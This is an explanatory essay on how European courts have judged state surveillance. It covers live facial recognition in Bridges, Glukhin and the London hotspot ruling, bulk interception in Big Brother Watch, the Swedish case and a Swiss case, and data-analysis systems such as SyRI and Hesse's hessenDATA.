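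The Metropolitan Police has since had its software tested by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which used footage from real deployments and reported in 2023. According to Lindsey Chiswick, a senior official of the force, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender. Nobody challenged this in the London case, but Holgate and Farbey were not shown the text of the report, so the case did not settle whether such a test is enough.

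Bridges won a declaration for all these failings, in wording that South Wales Police had proposed. Both sides agreed that he needed no other remedy.

### A protester on the Moscow underground

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. The police found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel, identified Glukhin within two days and arrested him at an underground station a week after the protest. Russian law allowed a person to demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities, unless they used a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Russian court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles, about €283.

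The police reports did not mention facial recognition, and Russian law did not require officers to record its use. Glukhin said officers had told him that the underground's cameras had identified him. The government did not answer when the European Court of Human Rights asked about this directly, but it defended the measures by citing a decree on cameras that detect wanted people in the underground. The judges took this as an implicit admission and accepted that the police had used the software both to identify Glukhin from the pictures and to find him on the trains.

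The judges held that facial recognition needs detailed rules on its scope and use and strong safeguards against abuse, and that the need for safeguards is even greater when it is used live. Russian law let the authorities process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", which seemed to cover any court proceedings. It did not limit the situations in which the police could use the software, the purposes they could use it for, the people they could look for or their use of sensitive data. The government did not point to any procedures for authorising a search or for examining, using and storing the results, or to any supervision or remedies.

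This list is the closest the Strasbourg court has come to a checklist for facial recognition, and it is longer than the Court of Appeal's. But its legal force is uncertain. The judges had "strong doubts" that Russian law met the legality test but made no separate finding on it, because they examined legality and necessity together. And since Russia had shown them none of these safeguards, the case does not settle whether a government that has most of them can do without the rest.

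The judges decided the case on necessity. They considered the police's methods particularly intrusive, so the government needed strong reasons to use them, and the strongest reasons to use live facial recognition. Information about someone's part in a peaceful protest also reveals their political opinions, which deserve special protection. Russia could point only to a minor offence that its own law did not treat as a crime. Glukhin had not blocked anyone's way, damaged anything or endangered anyone. The judges found unanimously that using facial recognition to trace him met no pressing social need, and warned that such use could discourage other people from protesting.

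The judges in *Glukhin* did not decide whether facial recognition is justified in general. At paragraph 85 they said so, and accepted that the fight against crime depends to a great extent on modern scientific techniques. They quoted the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who had recommended in 2020 that states never use the technology to identify peaceful protesters, but they did not adopt that rule. The ruling therefore bars the police from using it to find a peaceful protester over a trivial offence, but leaves open whether they may scan a crowd of demonstrators for someone suspected of a stabbing. The judges also did not weigh the effect on the other passengers whose faces the cameras must have scanned to find one man.

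It was also an easy case to decide against the state. Russia had stopped communicating with the court in March 2022 and left the Convention that September. It would be much harder to rule against a government that supplied evidence and defended using facial recognition to fight serious crime.

### London's hotspots

In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition software mistook Shaun Thompson, who was near London Bridge, for his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail. Officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The force replaced its policy that September. Holgate and Farbey ruled on the new policy, so they did not decide whether the one that applied to Thompson's stop was lawful.

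Under the new policy, the police may use live facial recognition only in three situations, which the policy calls use cases:

- They may support policing at a crime hotspot, or at a place where they think missing people are likely to be.
- They may protect critical infrastructure, or a public event where they have intelligence of a likely threat to public safety. In 2025 they used the cameras at Heathrow Airport and the Notting Hill Carnival.
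- They may go to a place where specific intelligence suggests that a person eligible for a watchlist is likely to be.

The argument in court was mostly about crime hotspots. To find them, analysts lay a fixed grid of hexagons over the map of London, each 400 metres between opposite corners. They score each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes did and the number of days with crimes. They also account for neighbouring hexagons' scores, so that moving a boundary by a few metres makes little difference. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command area. The police may place cameras in a hotspot or on access routes within about 300 metres of it.

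An outsider with the crime data could check much of this criterion. But the criterion is relative, so a quarter of each area will always be in the top quarter for crime, however safe the area becomes. A force that wanted to confine the cameras to dangerous places would also need an absolute threshold.

Under the definition, the police can identify a hotspot from crime data, from intelligence or from "operational experience as to future criminality". The claimants' lawyer, Dan Squires, who had also represented Bridges, argued that this last source was too vague to restrain anyone. The judges disagreed. They read the phrase as the force's collective knowledge of policing London, which the force had to use to show that a place belonged in the top quarter, unlike the single officer's hunch in the old stop and search case. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a police force to ignore its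 own experience.

The answer is sound but incomplete. The definition joins the three sources with "and/or", so on its face experience can be enough without any data. It is hard to see how experience alone could show that one hexagon ranks above three-quarters of the others. The judges also did not explain what would happen if an officer's experience and the scores disagreed.

Squires's main argument was that the people on the list didn't need any connection to the place. He said the police could look in north-east London for someone who lived and committed crimes in the south-west. The judges replied that the limits on purpose, people and place are connected. For each hotspot, a senior officer has to approve the main types of crime the deployment is meant to address. Suspects sought by the local command go on the list if they are suspected of those crimes, and much the same applies to people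 under court orders. In an area known for theft, for example, the police would be looking for suspected thieves.

The force's lawyer conceded that the link is missing for three of the five categories on a hotspot watchlist: people suspected of serious crime, people wanted by the courts, and offenders under special public protection arrangements. Holgate and Farbey did not think this mattered. They reasoned that as long as the list could help find somebody, adding other names made no difference to the rights of innocent passers-by.

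Figures elsewhere in the judges' own ruling suggest that the rights of Thompson, an innocent passer-by, depended very much on whose name was on the watchlist. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, the software wrongly matched about one face in 60,000 when the watchlist held 1,000 people, but one in 6,000 when it held 10,000, because each added name is another person a passer-by might resemble. The force has since raised its similarity threshold from 0.6 to 0.64, but longer lists still produce more false alerts.

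The last of the interlocking limits is proportionality. An authorising officer has to consider whether each deployment would achieve its purpose, whether a less intrusive method would do and whether the overall balance is fair, and must refuse any deployment that would be disproportionate. Squires objected that this merely told officers to obey the law, but the judges thought it did more because it gave practical examples. Officers need to take particular care near hospitals, places of worship, schools and polling stations, and when a deployment might deter people from a protest. The officer also works from a written application with assessments of the effects on the community, equality and data protection. The force normally announces deployments in advance.

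Together, these limits persuaded the judges that officers could not use the cameras arbitrarily. The judges refused to admit a mathematician's estimate of the share of London where the policy allowed the cameras, partly because the size of the area a policy covers does not determine whether it is arbitrary. That reasoning is correct under the legality test as English courts understand it, so a clear policy can pass while permitting extensive use of the cameras.

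Two problems make the judgment a less reliable guide to the earlier cases. First, Holgate and Farbey wrote that the Court of Appeal had found no violation of Bridges's Article 8 rights. This appears to be a slip, because the Court of Appeal formally declared that the scanning was not in accordance with the law under Article 8, and Holgate and Farbey themselves explained that a measure that fails this test violates the right. Second, they did not mention *Glukhin*, in which the Strasbourg judges described live facial recognition as particularly intrusive. The London judges, following the Court of Appeal, contrasted it with intrusive techniques such as bugging and DNA sampling. The two descriptions can be partly reconciled, since the police were looking for Glukhin and are not looking for most Londoners, but the London judges did not have to attempt this because they did not discuss the case.

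### What nobody argued in London

Thompson and his fellow claimant, Silkie Carlo, argued only that the policy left officers too much discretion, mainly over location. They accepted that the police had the power to use live facial recognition, and they did not challenge the choice of the top quarter as the cut-off for a hotspot. They also did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or rely on the equality duty that had helped Bridges to win.

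William Page, who teaches at Birmingham Law School, criticised the outcome on the media law blog Inforrm in May 2026. He wrote that the court had considered only whether the use of the cameras was foreseeable, not whether it was necessary. He concluded that the legality of the technology rests on an incomplete analysis.

The judges had some of the missing material. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case, had analysed the first eight months under the new policy. The police scanned about 1.7 million people in 130 deployments. The average watchlist had more than 15,500 names, compared with hundreds in South Wales, and the cameras found on average 0.06 per cent of the people listed, or roughly nine people for every 13,000 scanned. A court applying the proportionality test would want to know who those people were, what they had done, and whether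 officers could have found them through door-to-door enquiries.

Judges decide the case the parties bring, as Holgate and Farbey said when they rejected evidence that did not bear on the claimants' pleaded grounds. They had good reason not to rule on necessity, because neither side had argued it and the police would have had no fair chance to justify the numbers. The Court of Appeal had discussed proportionality when it didn't need to, but only after both sides had argued it in full.

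So Page's criticism applies better to how the claimants framed their case, and to anyone who treats the ruling as general approval, than to the judges. Page himself calls the claimants' arguments surprisingly narrow. They may have had tactical reasons, since a proportionality argument must have looked unpromising after the Court of Appeal called the effect on a passer-by negligible and refused to multiply it by the number of people affected. But the same judges had suggested that a court might be able to consider everyone affected if the challenge was to a general policy. Thompson and Carlo were challenging such a policy, and one of them had suffered much more than a momentary scan.

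In Bridges's case, the High Court found two deployments proportionate, each with fewer than 1,000 people on its watchlists. It also found them "strictly necessary" for law enforcement, as data protection law requires for processing biometric data. The Information Commissioner later tried to reopen that point, but the Court of Appeal held that it fell outside the grounds of appeal. English courts have not examined whether the conclusion still holds for a routine operation with watchlists about 20 times as long.

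Other points failed because the claimants had not prepared them. Squires suggested that the cameras might be used disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live. Holgate and Farbey accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could fail the legality test, but found the argument too undeveloped to decide. Some watchlists used in different places were the same length, which suggested that the police had reused them despite a policy of matching each list to its deployment. The judges agreed that this may have happened, but the claimants had challenged only the policy's wording, not how officers applied it. The judges also refused to speculate about permanent cameras, although the police had recently installed some in Croydon, in south London.

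Big Brother Watch said on the day of the judgment that it supported Thompson's effort to appeal. An appeal on the same grounds would test the reasoning about hotspots and interlocking limits, but it would be unlikely to address necessity, because appeal judges normally keep to the issues argued in the lower court.

### Safeguards after the three rulings

| Issue | Demanded | Accepted as enough | Never tested in these cases |
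|---|---|---|---|
| Who is on the watchlist | Published criteria that do not leave the choice to individual officers (Court of Appeal) | Defined categories, three of the five with no link to the location (Holgate and Farbey) | Whether each category is necessary; reuse of a list in different places |
| Where the cameras go | Published criteria for locations (Court of Appeal) | Top-quarter crime hotspots and their access routes (Holgate and Farbey) | Whether a top-quarter cut-off is proportionate; permanent cameras |
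| Faces that match nobody | A firm rule of automatic and almost immediate deletion (Court of Appeal) | Immediate deletion, with unmatched faces blurred on officers' screens (Holgate and Farbey) | Whether later audits confirm the deletion |
| Approval and supervision | Strong safeguards against abuse, especially for live use (European Court of Human Rights) | Written approval by a police officer, under a chain of command (Holgate and Farbey) | Whether Strasbourg would accept approval from inside the force |
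| Bias in the software | The force's own enquiry or independent verification (Court of Appeal) | Nothing so far | The Metropolitan Police's laboratory test |
| Protests | The strongest justification for live use; a peaceful protester's minor offence is not enough (European Court of Human Rights) | Guidance that officers consider the deterrent effect (Holgate and Farbey) | Scanning a demonstration for people suspected of serious crime |
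| Necessity and overall balance | A fair balance between policing and privacy | Two short deployments, judged by their effect on one man (Court of Appeal) | London's policy as a whole, with everyone scanned taken into account |

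## What the bulk interception rulings require

Bulk interception is secret, unlike the facial recognition trial in South Wales. On 25 May 2021, in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights decided what safeguards must protect people who cannot know that an agency has intercepted their messages.

The case began after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents in 2013 about American and British surveillance. Journalists and human rights organisations then complained about GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, which was tapping the undersea cables that carry internet traffic between countries. Each cable can hold several channels, called bearers, and about 100,000 bearers make up the global internet. According to a 2015 parliamentary committee report, GCHQ tapped only a very small percentage of them, but it seems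 to have intercepted everything that crossed the bearers it chose.

### Searching without a suspect

The court had developed its older rules in cases about telephone tapping by criminal investigators. Those rules required national law to set out which offences could justify a tap and whose communications the authorities could intercept, and to limit how long the tap lasted. The law also had to say how officers would examine and store the results, what precautions they would take when sharing them, and when they had to erase them. In 2006 and 2008, the court had also used these six safeguards to judge German and British systems of bulk interception.

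In 2021 the judges decided that the first two, the list of offences and the categories of people, were "not readily applicable" to bulk interception. They also dropped the requirement of reasonable suspicion, which they called "less germane". An investigator who taps a telephone already has a suspect, but an agency that intercepts in bulk is often looking for a threat nobody has identified, which it could not do if it had to name a suspect first. The judges added that bulk interception is generally directed at international communications, often those of people abroad whom the state could not monitor in other ways. Even when an agency looks for a particular person, it does not tap that person's device, and sees only the messages that cross a chosen bearer.

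In place of the two lost safeguards, national law must clearly state the grounds for bulk interception and the circumstances in which an agency may intercept someone's communications.

Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, the Portuguese judge, agreed that the UK had violated Article 8 but rejected most of this reasoning. He thought the government's argument was circular: interception could not depend on suspicion because it was untargeted, and it was untargeted because it did not depend on suspicion. He also doubted that the system was mainly directed at foreigners. The government had told the court that analysts might search communications data, such as who contacted whom and when, many thousands of times a week for people known or believed to be in the UK.

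Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak took a middle position, which is harder to answer. They accepted that an agency cannot name its suspects when it starts collecting. But once an analyst searches the collected traffic for a particular email address, the agency has a target, and the search closely resembles an ordinary telephone tap. At that point, they argued, the agency should have to show an objective observer that the person may be involved in activities that threaten national security, or in contact with someone who is. The agency could still search for unknown threats by other means. The majority argued that bulk interception is preventive, but that does not explain why a search for a known person should need no suspicion.

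### Whether to intercept, and how

The judges gave states a wide margin of appreciation, or discretion, in deciding whether to intercept communications in bulk. They justified this by citing terrorism, trafficking and the sexual exploitation of children, which are often the work of international networks that know how to avoid detection, and cyberattacks, which an agency can detect only in digital traffic. They gave states less discretion in how they run such a system because the potential for abuse is considerable and the public can see very little of what the agency does.

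Pinto de Albuquerque objected that a wide choice at the start undermines strict control later. He also argued that European states largely agree on the matter, which would normally narrow the margin. Citing the court's research, he counted 23 states that explicitly or implicitly prohibited untargeted bulk interception and only seven that practised it. The figures weaken the majority's case, though perhaps less than they first seem to, because the 23 include not only Italy, Poland and Ukraine but also Andorra, Monaco and San Marino, which probably gave up little by doing without it.

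The narrower margin takes the form of what the court calls end-to-end safeguards, which follow the data through the agency as the intrusion grows.

A body independent of the government must approve the interception before it begins. The body need not be a court, but it must know the purpose of the operation and which bearers or routes the agency is likely to tap, so that it can judge whether they are necessary and proportionate. The authorisation must also identify at least the categories of selectors. The judges did not insist on a full list, because agencies use many selectors and need to change them quickly.

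If a selector, such as an email address, belongs to an identifiable person, the agency must record why using it is necessary and proportionate. Someone else must check that justification before the search, but the checker may work for the same agency.

An independent authority must supervise every stage, and the agency must keep records detailed enough to make this possible. Anyone who suspects their communications were intercepted must be able to complain to a body that is independent of the government, hears both sides as far as possible, and gives reasoned and binding decisions. The agency does not have to notify the people affected. The judges thought a complaints body open to everyone might protect people better than a duty to notify, since exceptions for national security could leave that duty with little practical effect.

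The court considered safeguards most necessary when an analyst examines a particular person's communications, yet it required independent approval only for the operation as a whole and accepted internal approval for the search that singles that person out. Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak wanted a judge to approve such searches, because a colleague of the analyst could hardly be impartial about the request. The best argument for the majority's solution is the large number of searches, although Pinto de Albuquerque, drawing on his experience as a criminal judge, replied that large-scale intrusions need safeguards on the same scale.

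### The eight criteria

Paragraph 361 of the judgment contains the list that governments and national courts now work from. The judges ask whether national law clearly defines eight matters. They went through the list for the UK's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, together with its published code of practice:

1. The grounds on which bulk interception may be authorised. In the UK these were national security, serious crime, and economic well-being where it also concerned national security. The judges thought them fairly broad but did not object.
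2. The circumstances in which an individual's communications may be intercepted. GCHQ had to choose the bearers most likely to carry communications with someone outside the British Islands. The judges accepted this, since a sender cannot control a message's route and tighter rules on bearers would not help anyone to foresee interception.
3. The procedure for authorisation. A government minister, the Secretary of State, issued the warrants, so the UK failed here.
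4. The procedures for selecting, examining and using the material. Analysts had training and security vetting, and had to justify looking at a communication. The judges found these rules adequate apart from those on selectors and the vague description of what analysts could examine.
5. The precautions for passing material to others. GCHQ had to take reasonable steps to ensure that foreign agencies stored the material securely and restricted its further disclosure, which was enough.
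6. The limits on how long interception and storage last, and the rules on erasure. Warrants expired after three or six months unless the minister renewed them. The judges accepted the rules but wanted the UK to publish the shorter storage periods that it had disclosed only during the case.
7. Supervision by an independent authority with powers to deal with breaches. A commissioner who had held high judicial office did this, and the judges were satisfied.
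8. Independent review afterwards, by a body with adequate powers. Anyone who suspected interception could go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which could see secret documents, cancel warrants and order the destruction of records. The judges called it a "robust" remedy.

The list contains few standards. A law could define its authorisation procedure clearly and still give the decision to the head of the agency. The standards come from the judgment's earlier paragraphs on end-to-end safeguards, which are much more specific about authorisation than about the grounds for interception. The three concurring judges complained that the majority asked for clear "grounds" without indicating which grounds a state may choose. The UK statute did not define national security, and its definition of "serious crime" included any offence committed by a large number of people with a common purpose.

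### Three missing checks in the UK

All 17 judges found a violation of Article 8. The majority identified three fundamental defects, all concerning checks that should happen before an analyst sees anything.

The first was the minister's power to issue warrants. GCHQ had to explain why each operation was necessary and proportionate, and several officials reviewed the application before it reached the minister, but nobody outside the government had to agree. Pinto de Albuquerque noted that in 2016 the authorities issued 3,007 interception warrants of all kinds and refused only five requests, which he took as proof that the minister's role was to rubber-stamp applications. The figures are also consistent with the government's explanation that officials and lawyers had already stopped or corrected the weak applications. The judges did not have to choose between these explanations, because they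 objected to leaving the decision within the government.

The application also did not have to mention categories of selectors, the search terms that determine whose messages an analyst can read. The minister therefore approved a search without knowing what kinds of terms GCHQ would use. A certificate issued with the warrant was meant to limit what analysts examined, but it could be as general as "material providing intelligence on terrorism".

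Finally, no second person had to approve a selector tied to an individual. The analyst chose a reason from a drop-down menu and added a written explanation. The commissioner could inspect these records later, and wrote in 2016 that he was impressed by their quality. But the judges wanted someone to check the justification before the search, when a refusal could still prevent the intrusion.

The ruling covered only the 2000 Act, which, as the court's press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021) points out, Parliament had since replaced.

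Pinto de Albuquerque thought that even the parts of the system that the court accepted were weak. The commissioner worked part-time, and the Prime Minister appointed him and could dismiss him. He could neither refer a serious error to the tribunal nor tell the victim about it, and he had failed to discover unlawful surveillance of two of the applicants, Amnesty International and the South African Legal Resources Centre. The majority relied instead on how much the commissioner's office inspected. In 2016 it examined 970 interception warrants, equivalent to 61 per cent of those in force at the end of the year. The sample was large, but the missed cases suggest that the inspections did not reliably reveal what happened after a warrant was issued.

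### Journalists, and messages from abroad

The judges also found a breach of Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression, because the UK did too little to protect journalists' confidential material. An agency that uses a selector it knows to be connected with a journalist may learn more than it would from a court order to name one source. The judges compared such a search to a police raid on a journalist's home or workplace. A judge or another independent body must therefore approve in advance any such selector, and any other that is highly likely to pick up confidential journalistic material. They may approve it only if there is "an overriding requirement in the public interest" and no less intrusive measure would be enough.

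As soon as an agency realises it has come across journalistic material by accident, it needs independent approval to keep or examine it. The UK's code required officials only to give "particular consideration" to such material and to document their reasons if they sought it deliberately.

These rules show that independent approval of individual selectors is possible, at least for a small group of people. Pinto de Albuquerque asked why others could not have the same protection for their communications data. The majority had a reason to treat journalists differently, since sources may stop talking to the press if they fear exposure, but that does not show that approval would be impractical for everyone else.

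By 12 votes to five, the judges upheld the UK's rules for obtaining intercepted messages from foreign agencies. They were satisfied that the law set out when an agency could ask for material and that the commissioner and the tribunal provided supervision and review, but they did not require independent approval of the request. Pinto de Albuquerque, who dissented, illustrated the result with a message from one Londoner to another that travels through a server in the United States. An independent body must have approved the operation if GCHQ intercepts the message as it leaves Britain, but not if the NSA intercepts it at the other end of the same cable and gives GCHQ a copy. Lemmens, Vehabović, Ranzoni and Bošnjak also dissented, because they saw no reason why protection should depend on which agency had tapped the cable. Pinto de Albuquerque's example is persuasive, since an outsider still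 needs to check a government's purpose when it asks an ally for help.

### Sweden's different weaknesses

Sweden had the safeguard that the UK lacked. Its signals intelligence agency, the FRA, needed a permit from a special Foreign Intelligence Court, for at most six months at a time. A separate inspectorate, chaired by current or former judges, gave the FRA access to the bearers after checking that the permit covered them. The inspectorate also inspected the FRA 102 times in eight years, sometimes examining the selectors in detail. A smaller panel of the Strasbourg court had cleared this system in 2018, as Voorhoof (2021) recounts in *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber): Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden*.

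Centrum för rättvisa, a Swedish foundation that represents people in lawsuits against the state, had brought the case because it feared its own communications might be intercepted. It asked the Grand Chamber, the court's largest formation, to review the case. The foundation explained on the website about:intel that the panels that decided the Swedish and British cases in 2018 seemed to disagree about how far strong safeguards in one area could offset weak ones in another.

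The Grand Chamber ruled on Sweden's bulk interception system on the same day as *Big Brother Watch* and found a violation by 15 votes to two. Its press release, *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021), says that the system's main features met the Convention's requirements. The violation resulted from three narrower defects.

In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), the judges found a procedural shortcoming in Sweden's rules on deletion. Swedish law had several rules on destroying personal data, but none clearly required the FRA to destroy other intercepted material that it no longer needed. The gap could affect messages without personal data from organisations such as the foundation that brought the case, though the judges expected such cases to be rare.

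The judges considered the rules on foreign partners a more significant problem. No law required Swedish officials to consider the privacy of the people concerned when deciding whether to send intelligence abroad.

The remaining defect was in the review of complaints. Anyone, whatever their nationality, could ask the inspectorate to investigate whether the FRA had unlawfully intercepted their messages. But the inspectorate also supervised the FRA and gave it access to the bearers, so it might have to judge its own work and be tempted to overlook a mistake. It told complainants only that it had investigated and gave no reasons, so nobody outside could learn how it interpreted the law or whether it had looked carefully. The judges cited the UK's tribunal as proof that a state can combine secrecy with a proper review.

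They added that this weakness mattered more because they knew too little about how the Foreign Intelligence Court approved selectors in practice or how the FRA applied the deletion rules. Secrecy therefore counted somewhat against Sweden, whereas courts often defer to the government when they lack information.

### The criteria in a Swiss court

A national court can apply the Strasbourg criteria to a system that the Strasbourg court has never examined. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court did so on 19 November 2025, according to its media release *Bulk interception of cross-border communication is not compatible with fundamental rights* (2025). The association Digitale Gesellschaft and several individuals, including journalists and a lawyer, had asked for an end to the Federal Intelligence Service's monitoring of radio and cable traffic. The service searches communications that cross the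 Swiss border, but may not process signals if both the sender and the recipient are in Switzerland.

In the Swiss case, the judges took their standards from *Big Brother Watch* and particularly emphasised prior approval, continuous supervision and later review. They found that people could sufficiently foresee when the service might monitor communications. An independent court also had to authorise the monitoring in advance, so Switzerland, like Sweden, already had the independent approval that the UK had lacked.

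The law also did not ensure that the service processed only relevant and accurate data, and it did not protect journalists' sources or other privileged communications, such as those between lawyers and their clients. The supervision of the information gathering and the remedy for people who wanted a review afterwards were not effective enough. The court concluded that the system violated the Swiss constitution and the Convention. The monitoring should in principle stop, it said, but it gave lawmakers five years to correct the faults first. The parties could appeal to the Federal Supreme Court.

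The Swiss judges used the Strasbourg list as a starting point rather than a complete code. None of the eight criteria mentions the accuracy of data, though the fourth could be read to cover it. The Strasbourg judges had ruled on journalists' confidential material, and the Swiss court also found the protection of lawyers' communications inadequate. This makes the criteria more useful to a claimant than a ruling against one British statute would otherwise be.

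### What a global assessment can trade away

The Strasbourg judges weigh the eight criteria together in a "global assessment", which also considers how the system works in practice and any evidence of abuse. A strong safeguard can make up for a weak one, so failing one criterion does not always mean a violation.

The judges said that a state may allow interception on relatively wide grounds, as the UK did, if the rest of the system contains enough guarantees to compensate. In Sweden, no law required anyone to cancel a permit that was no longer needed, so it could remain valid for months. The judges would have preferred an explicit rule, but accepted that the authority that had requested the intelligence could withdraw its request, and that the inspectorate could intervene.

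The judges' treatment of communications data is more troubling. The minister had to personally approve a selector before a UK analyst could use it to find the messages of someone known to be in the British Islands, but this protection did not cover data about messages. The judges had just explained that such data can reveal as much as the content, yet they did not treat the gap as decisive because analysts had to record their reasons and the commissioner could inspect them. The government had argued that personal approval was not feasible for so many searches, so the larger number of searches became a reason to accept a weaker check on each one.

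Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak objected that this method makes every safeguard "reparable". They argued that if a safeguard is a minimum, its absence should always lead to a violation, regardless of the rest of the system. Pinto de Albuquerque made the same complaint, objecting that the majority called safeguards "fundamental" and then allowed states to trade them off. He predicted that secret services in some countries would take advantage of this.

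Under a stricter test, Sweden would have failed for its missing cancellation rule even if the inspectorate dealt with the problem perfectly well. But under a flexible test, neither a government nor its citizens can be sure in advance which safeguards a system can do without, which is awkward because the test is partly about foreseeability.

The two rulings suggest limits to how far one safeguard can make up for the absence of another. The UK's later checks, an effective commissioner and a robust tribunal, could not make up for the lack of prior approval. Sweden had prior approval by a court and effective supervision, but these did not compensate for its poor review of complaints and other gaps. The judges found several defects in each country's system, so it is uncertain whether one alone would have been enough for a violation.

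### Three established systems that failed

Critics of procedural review are right that the judges accepted bulk interception as vital to security without seeing the secret evidence. They relied partly on an independent reviewer who had seen it and found no adequate alternative. Pinto de Albuquerque pointed out that the government had not even told the court how many bearers it tapped or how many selectors it used. He accused the majority of treating whatever is useful as permissible, although the Convention requires necessity. Duroy and Scheinin add that SURVEILLE, an EU-funded research project, had already tried to compare usefulness with intrusion, which the court did not do. In 2015 it asked experts to score surveillance methods on both, and mass surveillance scored medium at best for usefulness and very high for intrusion. These scores depend heavily on the experts' judgement, but the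 court could have weighed them.

Even well-organised states can fail these criteria. The UK, Sweden and Switzerland all failed despite having statutes and official oversight bodies. In Sweden and Switzerland, a court also approved interception in advance, which many people would regard as the most important safeguard. Centrum för rättvisa, whose director accepts that surveillance plays a vital role in keeping people safe, called the two Strasbourg rulings a major milestone for privacy.

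But a government can correct nearly all of these defects without tapping fewer cables. It can appoint an independent body to approve warrants, list the categories of selectors, require a second official to check any search for a named person, add a rule on deletion and give complainants reasons for decisions. Interception would shrink only if the people doing the new checks refused requests, and the Strasbourg judges mostly let those people decide what is proportionate. The judges set a stricter test for searches involving journalists, which the approving body has to refuse unless an overriding public interest justifies them.

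## When courts have stopped a system or limited its design

Between 2020 and 2024, four European courts each ruled on a law that let the state search data about large numbers of people. A court in The Hague removed the legal basis for a Dutch fraud-detection system, and one in Karlsruhe restricted what German police could analyse. A court in Luxembourg barred self-learning software from passenger screening, and one in Strasbourg rejected a Russian law that would have weakened encryption for everyone. In most of these cases, the government could still have built a narrower version.

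### A risk model the judges could not see

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch system for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. A group of public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, could ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run it on their combined records. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including data on work, property, debts, education and pensions. The government used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it regarded as problem areas.

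A processing agency first replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. Software then awarded points for each risk indicator it found, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged anyone who scored above a fixed cut-off. The agency turned the codes for those people back into names, and analysts at the labour inspectorate decided who was worth investigating. Those people became the subject of a risk report, though nobody had to tell them so. The ministry could keep the report for up to two years, and the police could request it.

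The government refused to disclose the indicators or the model because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It described the model as a simple decision tree, while the civil society organisations that had sued called it deep learning. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges wrote that they could not check the government's description. They assumed that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the law allowed it.

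The judges left the legality test undecided and ruled on proportionality. They accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that a system like SyRI could be a reasonable response, and they did not require the government to prove in advance that it worked. But they found that SyRI did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy, because nobody outside the government could verify what it did. People could hardly defend themselves against a risk report without knowing what had caused it. The judges also saw a risk that the model treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud, and they could not check whether anything prevented this.

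The analysts' check for false alarms did not save the system, because how they made the final selection was also secret. No one independent reviewed a whole project before it began. Each public body considered only whether its own data were necessary, and the committee that advised the minister was made up of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

The court's order was more modest than its reasoning. The judges declared that the provisions on SyRI did not bind four of the claimant organisations or the people they represent. They did not order the government to disclose its models or destroy the data it had collected. The order's wording also did not require the government to stop using SyRI, although a report by the American Society of International Law says that it did. The difference probably mattered little in practice, because one of the claimants, Privacy First, represented the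 privacy interests of all Dutch citizens.

The judgment did not rule out a revised SyRI. The judges said that risk profiles do not in themselves breach Article 8, and that other legal safeguards might compensate for a lack of insight into the model. The government could have published the model and used less data, or perhaps let an independent body examine the model in confidence. If the government was right that publication would make the model useless, publishing it would have meant giving up the tool.

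### How the German court grades an intrusion

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis platform from the American company Palantir, and called its version hessenDATA. The platform links police databases that used to be separate. One of them, the case management system, holds records of nearly everything the police deal with, including the names of witnesses, people who file complaints and people involved in traffic accidents. By late 2022 the police were using hessenDATA in about 14,000 cases a year, and 2,099 people had access to it. In about 12,000 of those cases the police were trying to prevent serious offences, and in the rest they were trying to avert a danger. Hamburg passed a nearly identical law in 2019 but had not used it.

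The German constitution protects informational self-determination, a person's right to control the use of their data. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the German Federal Constitutional Court held that analysing data the police already have can interfere with that right separately from the original collection. Software that links a witness statement to a car registration and a phone record may reveal something that none of the three shows by itself.

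The seriousness of the interference depends mainly on the data and the method. It grows with the amount of data, the number of sources and the number of people included who aren't suspected of anything. A law can make the interference less serious by excluding biometric data or material from social networks, setting short storage periods, or requiring officers to add files by hand for each analysis.

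The least intrusive method is a cross-check, in which an officer enters a known person's details and the software looks for matches. The interference is more serious if the software takes further steps automatically, or looks for statistical patterns without a search term based on known facts. It is particularly serious if the software rates how dangerous somebody is. Self-learning systems can be especially intrusive because they refine police profiles or create new ones, and their results become increasingly hard to check. The judges added that if a private company or a foreign state supplies the software, outsiders might manipulate it or access the data unnoticed.

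These factors determine when the police may use the analysis:

| What the analysis can do | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Intrude seriously, for example by producing profiles of people's movements, behaviour or relationships | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Intrude less, because the law limits the data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a particularly weighty interest with a lower threshold than identifiable danger |
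| Reveal no more than officers could realistically find by hand, or only identify dangerous places | Compliance with the ordinary limits on using data for a new purpose may be enough |

A danger is identifiable if specific facts, not just general experience of crime, indicate what kind of incident may happen and that it will happen within a foreseeable time. The facts must also point to particular people closely enough for the police to direct the measure mostly at them.

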